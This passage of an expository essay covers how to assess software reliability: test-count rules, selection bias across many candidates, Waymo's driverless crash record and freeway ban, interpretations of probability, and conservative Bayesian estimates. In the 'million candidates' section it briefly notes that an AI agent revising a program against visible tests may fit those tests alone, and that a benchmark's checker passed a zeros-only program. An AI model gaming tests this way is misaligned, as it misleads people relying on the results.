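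Treating all failure rates alike is only one way to express ignorance. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that choosing another way can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude, and that classical confidence limits give much the same result. An observer can do better only by starting with strong confidence in the program. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins, and the test then adds almost nothing to that belief.

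A maker's good record doesn't provide that confidence either. If a design method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started out knowing nothing about its success rate should expect the next design to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI system whose first 20 designs all turned out well, that is 21/22, which leaves a chance of nearly 5 per cent that the next is bad. The formula assumes that the new design is like the old ones, which becomes doubtful once people give the system harder jobs. It also assumes that someone knows the first 20 turned out well, and nobody knows that if success means no more than one failure in 10^9 hours.

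Software can still be this reliable. Littlewood says that the service records of some airliners have borne out their makers' claims, but that learning this afterwards is very different from being justified in claiming it beforehand. A good service record can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

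### Tests that resemble use

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose a program gets 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs wrong and 1 in 100 unusual ones. If one test in 1,000 is unusual, its pfd in testing is about 2 in 100,000. If one input in 20 is unusual in real use, its pfd there is about 51 in 100,000. The program has a 55 per cent chance of passing 29,956 tests, and the tester would then claim a pfd below 1 in 10,000, although the pfd in real use is about five times that. More tests with the same mix of inputs would only make the estimate of the pfd in testing more precise.

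This problem arose at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where about 100,000 lines of software help to shut down the reactor in an emergency. Before the station got its licence, engineers tested the software intensively, but they couldn't calculate a pfd from the results because the tests weren't a representative sample of emergencies. Littlewood reports that the experts weighed this testing together with other evidence and agreed on a pfd of 10^-3. The original requirement was 10^-4, but a reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that 10^-3 was enough. After licensing, engineers ran statistical tests on the scale needed for 99 per cent confidence in a pfd of 10^-4, which is about 46,000 demands.

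The tests must also be independent. If the pixelated amplifier sends 1,000 bursts of signal a second, it sends 29,956 bursts in about half a minute, but all of them share one circuit board, one temperature and one supply voltage. If the amplifier fails only on hot afternoons, that half-minute is closer to a single test than to 30,000. Likewise, a tester who replays each of 300 traffic scenes with 100 small variations has run 30,000 tests. But if a fault depends on the scene, they count as only 300, and the supported limit on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

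Restarting a program before each test can hide failures that depend on its history. If a counter overflows after fifty days of continuous running, no number of one-hour tests will reveal the overflow.

A run of successes supports a claim of reliability only if someone would have noticed the failures. The program that output only zeros would have passed KernelBench's test every time, even over a million runs.

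### A million candidates

The 3/p rule also does not hold if the test results were used to choose the design. Suppose a computer search generates a million candidates and runs 1,000 tests on each, and every candidate fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Each candidate's chance of passing all its tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so about 43 of the million will pass by luck.

An engineer who receives one of the 43, along with its record of 1,000 clean tests, would conclude from the rule that its pfd is below 0.3 per cent. Its pfd is actually 1 per cent, the same as that of every candidate the search rejected. The rule is valid for a design chosen before testing, but not for this one, which the engineer would never have seen if it had failed.

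Real searches are about this large. The one by Zhou and colleagues ranked up to 960,000 combiner patterns by their predicted error. Some patterns rank highly because they are good, and others because the neural network underestimated their error. The full simulation and the laboratory measurements are much better evidence than the winner's predicted error, because they were not used in the ranking.

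The engineer can guard against luck by choosing one of the 43 before running any fresh tests, then testing only that one. If its pfd is 1 per cent, it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 in a row. If she instead tests all 43 and keeps whichever passes, she repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale, because about two would pass by luck even if every one had a pfd of 1 per cent.

She could also make the original test stricter to allow for the number of candidates. To keep the expected number of lucky passes below 0.05, she needs

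1,000,000 × 0.99^n < 0.05,

which takes 1,673 tests per candidate. In general, a million candidates raise the requirement from about 3/p to about 17/p. That is surprisingly cheap, but it works only if the search can't learn from the tests. An AI agent that sees its results and revises its program may end up with something that suits those tests and little else, and no fixed multiplier allows for that. Fresh tests do, as long as the agent has never seen them.

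Repairs can have the same effect on a single program. Suppose a developer changes the program after each failure, restarts her count, and stops once she has 299 clean tests in a row. Even if her changes leave the pfd at 1 per cent, she will get that run after about 1,900 tests on average.

Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the clean tests since the last fix. He reasons that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so even a long record from before the fix doesn't guarantee that the program is still as good as it was. This rule is sound for one repair, but a developer who may restart the count as often as she likes also has to report how many times she restarted it.

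### 271 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars are the largest public trial of these ideas. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. The 3/p rule gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from their study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no company had driven much more than a million miles.

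Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, and chance alone can easily change a count of that size by seven.

Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and so deaths are not independent of each other. The correction is right but makes little difference, raising RAND's figure from 275 million miles to 291 million. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, makes the more serious objection that RAND's calculation uses only the miles a car has driven. Nobody would put a car on the road without many other precautions, so the useful question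 is how much the miles add to the confidence those precautions justify.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost exactly RAND's distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and percentages work out to roughly these numbers:

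| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The 3/p rule isn't needed for injuries, because there have been enough crashes to estimate the rate directly. Allowing for chance, the observed 183 is consistent with a true average of about 157 to 212 for this distance, far below 1,024. Even three serious crashes are informative, because the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, but not 58.

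Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on them. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article, summarises federal crash reports for the year to May 2026, which include one death. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove off.

If that was the only death in the 271.3 million miles, the record is mildly encouraging evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, but it falls well short of 95 per cent confidence. At the 2016 death rate, which RAND uses as its benchmark, human drivers would have had three deaths on average over that distance, and one or none about 20 per cent of the time. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about 435 million miles with one death, compared with 275 million with none. It might be reasonable to exclude a death that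 the Waymo car did so little to cause, but then deaths that human drivers did little to cause should also be excluded, which would lower the benchmark and raise the required number of miles again.

RAND's benchmark is also a national average that includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover city streets. The injury record is some evidence about deaths, since most things that prevent serious crashes should prevent fatal ones. How strong that evidence is depends on whether fatal crashes are just worse versions of the others or have causes of their own, and the mileage isn't enough to determine which.

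### Who counts, and against whom

Waymo published these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion after examining about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

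Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 per cent fewer than all human-driven cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. Distracted and drunk drivers may explain more, but a passenger deciding whether to get in should want them in the comparison, because they are on the road.

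Another critic, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that summary figures like these can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases. That problem is harder to fix by driving more miles.

### When the software changes

The 271.3 million miles come from successive versions of Waymo's software. The company adds them together because dividing them by version would leave too few for each. The combined total is reasonable for measuring the company's effect on road safety so far, but less reasonable for predicting what next month's version will do.

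If Littlewood's rule applied strictly, every update would set the count back to zero, which would matter little for common failures but would remove nearly all the evidence about rare ones. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two reports, according to Infobae. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes and caused about half a death. If a single new version had driven all those miles, its injury rate would already be fairly clear. But even a perfect record could not show that its death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

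A complete reset is too pessimistic for most updates, because much of the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers in other fields earn trust for a series of small improvements. They change one part, show that the new part is better, and rely on knowing how the parts interact. This works only while the interactions are simple and well understood. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that fixes to large programs eventually become as likely to do harm as good. The argument is even harder to make for learned networks, because retraining can change all of a network's parameters at once, leaving no unchanged part to rely on. How much of the old record carries over therefore depends on knowledge of the design, which people lack when the design is opaque.

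### The freeway suspension

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them. The cars began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, recalled its fleet in June and returned to freeways in July.

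On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company suspended freeway rides everywhere else the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

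The ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure, because the injury data describe city streets, and closed lanes and rolling roadblocks at freeway speed are different driving conditions. Waymo also says that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. A car that drives through a closed site when no worker is in its way adds a crash-free mile to the record, so the crash rate can fall while the danger grows. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported the ban along with the newspaper's own analysis, which showed Waymo's crash rate per mile falling.

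Three cars entered the same site. Cars that share software tend to share mistakes, so a situation that confuses one will probably confuse the next one to arrive. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions another example, in which Waymo cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. If many of the cars keep meeting the same rare situations, a million miles from a thousand cars is weaker evidence about such situations than the formula implies.

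The November incidents also came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Its freeway record may have looked clean from July to November. Littlewood's advice to start again from zero after a fix would have been right in this case, and anyone who followed it would have claimed very little reliability for the repaired software by the autumn.

### Modest claims

Much useful software does not need a figure anywhere near as low as 10^-9. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure reliability wherever they can, even if the figure is only right to within a factor of ten. His example is a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10^-2 and C with probability 10^-5. Since nobody knows the figure for A, engineers commonly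 enter an absurdly small one, such as 10^-31, which makes C look like the only part worth improving.

Suppose tests of A support a failure probability of 10^-2 at best. If A and B fail independently, they fail together with probability 10^-4, ten times the figure for C. The engineers should work on A and B first, and they need only 299 tests without a failure to support the 10^-2 figure for A.

Larger numbers of tests are also practical. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tested a control program already in service at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At this rate, a 32-core machine would run the 4.61 million tests needed to support a pfd of 10^-6 at 99 per cent confidence in under eight minutes. It would need less than four hours to try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals.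 Most of the testing time went on working out the right answers for comparison, since the program itself could handle about a million cases a second.

Ashmore accepts the limits that Butler and Finelli found. For a program that runs continuously, 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing, which he calls "stretching the bounds of plausibility". He also assumes that the test cases match real use, that the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, and that a computer can recognise a wrong answer. These conditions are easier to meet for a small controller than for a car. If they are met, an opaque program is no harder to test than a transparent one, because the tester never looks inside.

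Butler and Finelli saw only two choices for life-critical systems, either to accept lower reliability requirements for the software or to give up measuring whether it meets them, and they liked neither. British guidelines for nuclear power accepted lower requirements. Littlewood and Strigini report that assessors could never assume a probability of failure on demand below 10^-4 for safety-critical software, however well it had done in tests. A station that needed higher reliability had to have separate protection.

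## Whether reliability has one precise probability

A program's probability of failure on demand (pfd), such as 1 in 10,000, depends on both the program and its operational profile, the mix of inputs it meets in use. An ordinary program fails on the same inputs every time, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, recall software experts who concluded from this that software reliability was a meaningless idea. A pfd is still meaningful because which inputs arrive is a matter of chance.

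If a shutdown program fails whenever it is freezing outside and a certain pump is restarting, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on where it is used. The same program might fail on 1 in 1,000 demands at a plant in Finland, 1 in 100,000 at a plant in Scotland, and none at a plant in Singapore.

### Three readings of one number

Philosophers disagree about what a probability is, and each of the main views gives the Scottish figure of 1 in 100,000 a different meaning.

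On the frequency view, a system's probability of failure is the share of demands on which it fails in a very long run. This definition works well for a program that answers thousands of requests a minute. But an emergency shutdown system may face only one demand a year over a forty-year life. That is too few for a long run, so the figure would describe an imaginary plant that ran unchanged for millions of years.

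On the propensity view, the figure measures a physical tendency to fail, which exists even if there is only ever one demand. But it is hard to say what has this tendency. Given a particular input, the program is certain to fail or certain not to, so the tendency has to belong to the program, the plant and the Scottish weather together, and an engineer who understood every line of the code would still not know how strong the tendency is.

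The third view treats the figure as a degree of belief, or *credence*. It is how strongly a person should expect a failure on the next demand, given the evidence she has. The figure changes as she learns more, and a colleague with different evidence can reasonably have a different figure for the same plant.

Bishop and colleagues combine two of these ideas. They treat the pfd as an unknown fact about the program in its setting, and the assessor spreads her credence over its possible values. The average of those values, weighted by her credence, is the expected pfd, which is her credence that the program will fail on the next demand.

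Even when an assessor's beliefs are exact, averaging them into a single probability of failure on demand (pfd) can leave out important information. If she thinks it equally likely that a program never fails and that it fails on 1 demand in 100, her expected pfd is 1 in 200, a value she is sure the program does not have. That figure is right for the next demand. But she should give the program about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, because it will survive them if it never fails and almost certainly won't otherwise. Someone who knew only the figure of 1 in 200 would calculate the chance as 0.995^1000, or 0.7 per cent.

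### Which designs to compare it with

The obvious basis for an assessor's credences is the record of similar designs. Suppose a supplier has delivered 400 control programs written by AI, of which 20 were faulty. One of the 100 programs with a machine-checked proof was faulty, as were three of the ten that ran on a new type of processor. The next program has a proof and runs on the new processor. Its chance of being faulty is 5 per cent, 1 per cent or 30 per cent, depending on which of these groups the assessor uses. She would prefer to use programs with both features, but the supplier may have delivered only one such program.

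This is the *reference class problem*. Philosophers usually treat it as an objection to the frequency view, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of all the main interpretations of probability have it. A propensity, for instance, is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce some outcome, and the same program and plant belong to many kinds. Credences avoid the problem only if people may believe whatever they like. If people must match their credences to past failure rates, they need to know which rates to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise finds that switching from propensities to credences doesn't solve the problem, because the hard question is which facts should constrain the credences.

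Hájek thinks that part of the problem disappears if people treat every probability as conditional. The program then has one chance of being faulty given that it has a proof, and may have another given that it runs on the new processor, but it has no unconditional chance that these figures could disagree about. The program's pfd is already conditional on the operational profile, so anyone who understands the three plants would name a plant when asking for it. But Hájek concedes that someone who has to act still needs to know which conditional probability to act on.

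*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once can use statistical tools to keep the problem small, although those tools can't settle any single case. A company that ships thousands of AI-written programs a month could check its predicted fault rates against many overlapping groups and correct them where they are wrong. Someone assessing a single reactor program can't do this, and no one could have done it for the first pixelated amplifier. Its only large class was amplifiers in general, nearly all of which were built from parts that engineers understood.

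### Exact credences or ranges

If the evidence supports 1, 5 and 30 per cent about equally well, the assessor might say "between 1 and 30 per cent" instead of choosing one figure. Philosophers dispute whether a perfectly rational person could give only a range.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, begins with a case that favours ranges of probability over exact values. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. No statistics apply to whether the next object will be toothpaste, and any exact probability, such as 54 per cent, seems unjustified. The philosopher James Joyce holds that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On his view, even a being with unlimited time and brainpower would have no reason to choose 54 over 53. Mark Kaplan calls the opposite view "the sin of false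 precision".

Elga rejects ranges because of what they allow people to do. Let H be any uncertain statement, for example that an opaque program will fail within a year. Someone offers two bets, one straight after the other, and announces both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 whatever happens. If a person's credence in H is p, her expected gain from A is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60 per cent. Her expected gain from B is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40 per cent. Any exact credence is below 60 per cent or above 40 per cent, so a person who has one always takes at least one bet. But if her credence is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, the expected gain from A lies anywhere between −$5 and $12.50, and that from B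 between −$7.50 and $10. Neither bet is clearly good, so she may turn down both and give up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

Elga considers several rules that would stop her from refusing both bets. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45 per cent. But then she would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and an exact price is as hard to justify as an exact credence. She could narrow her range whenever she acts, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga objects that if she cares only about money, B has the same consequences whether or not she was offered A first, so the earlier offer can't make it irrational to refuse B.

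Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can choose sensibly over a sequence of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, compares an imprecise credence to a vague word. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some statements about baldness are true wherever one draws the line. Similarly, every exact credence between 10 and 80 per cent recommends at least one of the bets, so a defender of ranges could say that refusing both is definitely wrong, although it is indefinite which one she should take.

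In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend choosing the option whose worst expected result is best, a rule that engineers may recognise. Someone who applies this rule to each bet separately refuses both, since A could have an expected loss of $5 and B one of $7.50. But she knows that B is coming, and that she would take it if she already held A, because the two bets together guarantee her $5. If she refused A, she would refuse B too and gain nothing, so she takes both. Her range still affects her other decisions. She would pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket and sell it for no less than $80.

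This answer seems good enough for anyone who assesses designs. Elga has shown that a range of probabilities is of little use without a rule for acting on it, and the worst-case rule avoids his absurd result. The rule makes people refuse many bets that are probably good, but in safety work that is often acceptable.

Even if Elga is entirely right, it does not follow that a design has one exact reliability. He says that two rational people with the same evidence might have different credences, as long as each credence is exact.

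### The worst case that fits the evidence

Engineers have their own informal way of handling uncertainty about a pfd. Bishop and colleagues describe someone who is 99 per cent confident that it is below 10^-5 and, to be on the safe side, claims only 10^-3. They ask whether this really is safe. The engineer has said nothing about the remaining 1 per cent, and in the worst case the program would then fail every time. The expected pfd is

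0.99 × 10^-5 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or ten times the supposedly safe claim. To support 10^-3 in this way, she would need slightly more than 99.9 per cent confidence in the 10^-5.

Tests help a great deal, because a program that always fails would fail the first one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses this. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs she can defend, updates every set of exact credences consistent with them on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer.

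For example, an assessor may be 90 per cent sure that a program never fails in its intended use, and have no other belief about its pfd. The program then passes 10,000 independent tests drawn from that use. Let q be its pfd if it can fail at all. The chance that it can fail and still passes is 0.1 × (1 − q)^10,000, while the chance that it can't fail, and therefore passes, is 0.9. Her expected pfd after the tests is

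E = 0.1 q (1 − q)^10,000 / (0.9 + 0.1 (1 − q)^10,000).

She doesn't know q, so she looks for the value that makes E largest:

| pfd if the program can fail (q) | Chance that such a program passes | Expected pfd after the tests (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | 5.0 × 10^-9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3.9 × 10^-6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9.1 × 10^-7 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 9.9 × 10^-8 |

A large q does little harm to the estimate because the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and a small q does little harm because failures would be so rare. The worst value is in between, and calculus finds it. For small q, (1 − q)^10,000 is very close to e^(−x), where x = 10,000q. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 10e^x gives

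E = (1/10,000) × x / (9e^x + 1).

This is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

9e^x (x − 1) = 1, or x ≈ 1.039.

So the worst q is about 1.04 in 10,000. At that point 9e^x equals 1/(x − 1), so x / (9e^x + 1) simplifies to x − 1, or 0.039. The worst-case expected pfd is therefore 0.039/10,000, or about 3.9 × 10^-6.

The calculation assumes that q has a single value. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, prove that no other choice gives a less favourable prediction. If the assessor spreads the 10 per cent over several values of q, the clean tests shift her credence towards the smaller ones, and her prediction is at least as favourable as for a single value with the same chance of passing. A formula from Bishop and Bloomfield gives a rough check. A program that starts with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most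 N/(et) after time t, where e is about 2.718. With a one-in-ten chance of a single fault, N is 0.1 on average, and the bound after 10,000 demands is 3.7 × 10^-6.

The answer depends heavily on the 90 per cent:

| Prior confidence that the program never fails | Worst-case expected pfd after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10^-5 |
| 80% | 8.5 × 10^-6 |
| 90% | 3.9 × 10^-6 |
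| 99% | 3.7 × 10^-7 |
| 99.9% | 3.7 × 10^-8 |

Once her confidence is high, cutting her doubt to a tenth cuts the answer to about a tenth, and so does running ten times as many tests. With no prior confidence, there is no useful limit, because q could be almost 1 and the program could have passed its tests through extreme luck. If she can defend only a range of confidence, say 80 to 95 per cent, she should use 80.

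A prior that looks pessimistic can give a much more optimistic result than the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against assuming that, if the program can fail, every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under that assumption, a faulty program fails half the time on average. Such programs fail tests almost at once, so passing counts as overwhelming evidence that the program has no faults. In the example, the expected pfd would be 1.1 × 10^-9, about 3,500 times lower than the worst case, entirely because of an assumption that the assessor had no evidence for.

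### Where the 90 per cent comes from

Confidence that a program never fails has two advantages over a low probability of failure on demand (pfd). It still holds if the mix of inputs changes, provided that no new kinds of input appear. It also puts a lower limit on long-term predictions. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who treats all failure rates alike gives a program that has not yet failed only a 50 per cent chance of running for as long again without failure. If she starts out 50 per cent sure that the program never fails, that chance is at least 83 per cent, whatever she believes about the other half. The chance of its running without failure for any longer period never drops below 50 per cent.

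Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses this kind of confidence to connect proof with reliability. A proof gives people a reason to believe that the probability of failure on demand is zero, although it doesn't provide a figure for that probability itself. If confidence in a verified Kuiper program were 90 per cent, the remaining 10 per cent would cover the chance of mistakes in the specification, the compiler and the rest of the trusted base. For a design that a search selected from a million candidates because it passed the tests, there may be no reason to start near 90 per cent.

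Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing the figure on a maker's record of similar fault-free products or on data about how many faults a verification method normally catches. Both sources are weaker than they seem, because nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults, only that none had shown up. Both also raise the reference class problem again. Expert opinion is not much better. People are good at judging probabilities when they soon learn how each prediction turned out, as weather forecasters do, but a software assessor sees few products and rarely learns their true pfds. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to test whether such confidence is justified.

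If the program fails even once, the assessor's 90 per cent confidence that it is fault-free drops to zero. Because she had no belief about how often a faulty program fails, the worst-case pfd is then close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right, since people do withdraw a supposedly fault-free product when it fails. An assessor who wants a useful estimate after a failure needs to defend a further belief about how unreliable a faulty program could be.

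Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution that covers such beliefs, with or without failures in the tests. In their example, an assessor who treats all pfds as equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests before she can be 99 per cent sure that the program will handle its next 46 demands. They then keep only the probabilities that her prior gives to a pfd below 10^-6, between 10^-6 and 10^-4, and above 10^-4. The worst case consistent with those three probabilities requires 46,861 clean tests. The assumption that all pfds within each range are equally likely had therefore reduced the required testing by about nine tenths.

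They stress that a prior can be cautious for one question and not for another. In the 90 per cent example, the worst case for the next demand is a q of about 1.04 in 10,000, but the worst case for surviving another 10,000 demands is 0.72 in 10,000. An assessor therefore can't work out one worst case and use it for every question.

Their method also bears on the dispute about ranges, since it starts from a collection of credences. Salako and Muhammad note that it amounts to choosing whether to accept or reject the software by the worst expected result of each option, the kind of rule that Sahlin and Weirich defend.

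### Too many clean tests

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. In their model, a failure may make the next test more likely to fail, less likely to fail, or neither. Their three hypothetical assessors begin 60, 63 and 83 per cent confident that a pfd is at most 10^-4. Each assigns a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation, where results come in clusters, and 5 per cent to negative correlation. As tests without failures accumulate, each assessor's worst-case confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. If they had assumed independence, it would have risen towards certainty.

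A simpler example shows why. Let an assessor believe that exactly one of the following is true:

- The pfd is 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent (80 per cent).
- The pfd is 1 in 1,000 and the tests are independent (15 per cent).
- The pfd is 1 in 1,000, but the tests all share some hidden condition, so the program passes all of them or fails all of them (5 per cent).

After 10,000 tests without a failure, she can practically rule out a bad program with independent tests, and her confidence that the program is good has risen to 94 per cent. Her confidence then falls to 85 per cent after 100,000 clean tests, 44 per cent after 300,000 and below 0.1 per cent after a million, because even a good program should fail about ten times in a million tests. A bad program whose tests share a hidden condition has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing them all, however many there are, so it becomes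 by far the best explanation for the clean record.

This also explains a strange result in the companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, where an assessor can be more confident after some failures than after none. If one of the 300,000 tests had failed and the next had passed, the assessor in the example would know that the tests did not all have to give the same result, and her confidence in the good program would rise from 44 per cent to almost 100. Usually, though, each failure greatly increases the number of tests an assessor needs.

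The decline depends on her having ruled out a program that never fails. If she moves half of the 80 per cent to that possibility, her confidence that the program is good levels off at 89 per cent. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results also suggest that allowing for a fault-free program brings the cautious and ordinary answers much closer together. A long clean record is also a reason to check the testing, because the tests may be too easy or the software that judges the results may miss failures, as KernelBench's did.

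### When the calculation may be wrong

Every figure in this section holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very small probabilities. Let X be a failure and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

If a calculation puts the chance of failure at 10^-9, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of failure is then 1 in 100, the total is

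10^-9 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10^-5.

This is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the calculated figure to 10^-12 would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. A program can check arithmetic better than a tired person can, but this only helps with the calculations. For example, the simulation of the optical components that Park and colleagues built was a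 flawed model because it left out rough edges.

When the calculated risk is 10^-9, doubt about the argument behind it raises the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. At a calculated risk of 30 per cent, doubt could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. No argument can ever be free of doubt, but the doubt can shrink, and a second argument that is independent of the first helps.

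The worst-case figure of 3.9 × 10^-6 needs the same correction. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests did not resemble real use, and the pfd would then be 1 in 100, the total rises to 1.4 × 10^-5. The first figure is conservative about the pfd, but it does not allow for errors in the assessor's own reasoning.

The inputs to this correction are guesses. If the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the chance of failure given a flaw is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the corrected failure probability for the 10^-9 calculation is between about 10^-7 and 10^-3. Someone could pick one number from that range to act on, as Elga would require, but its second digit would be arbitrary.

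### What to write down

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks for explicit claims, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the shutdown program, an honest statement might read as follows:

> Version 4.2 passed 10,000 independent tests drawn at random from the Scottish plant's demand records, with no failures or repairs. A failure means the valve is not shut within two seconds. Before the tests we were 90 per cent confident that the program never fails on such demands, because it has a machine-checked proof and we had reviewed the specification. On that basis, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 4 in a million. Allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance that our tests or reasoning are flawed, we put it at about 14 in a million. That allowance is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A single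 failure would void this statement.

This statement is much longer than "pfd below 10^-5", but each part affects the number. If it didn't name the plant, a reader in Finland might use the same figure for a program that fails there on 1 demand in 1,000. If it left out the 90 per cent, a reader who would have started at 50 per cent couldn't work out that her own figure is seven times higher before she allows for flaws. The words "on the next demand" matter too, because a longer period would need a different worst case.

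Official assessments have often not stated how confident the assessors were in their figures. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, experts accepted a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3 for the shutdown software, but Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the assessors were in that figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. British rules already required risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Members of a study group set up after the licensing suggested also requiring assessors to be as confident as reasonably practicable that a system has reached the required level of safety. Nobody had adopted this rule when Bishop and colleagues published their paper in 2011.

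## What knowing the mechanism would add

A reliability figure from a Scottish plant is of little use to an engineer in Singapore unless she knows which differences between the two plants affect the program. She can often identify them if she understands how the program works. Otherwise, she has to test it again and hope that she has thought of the right conditions. The best-studied example of the difference that understanding makes is a small circuit from the 1990s.

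### One hundred cells and no clock

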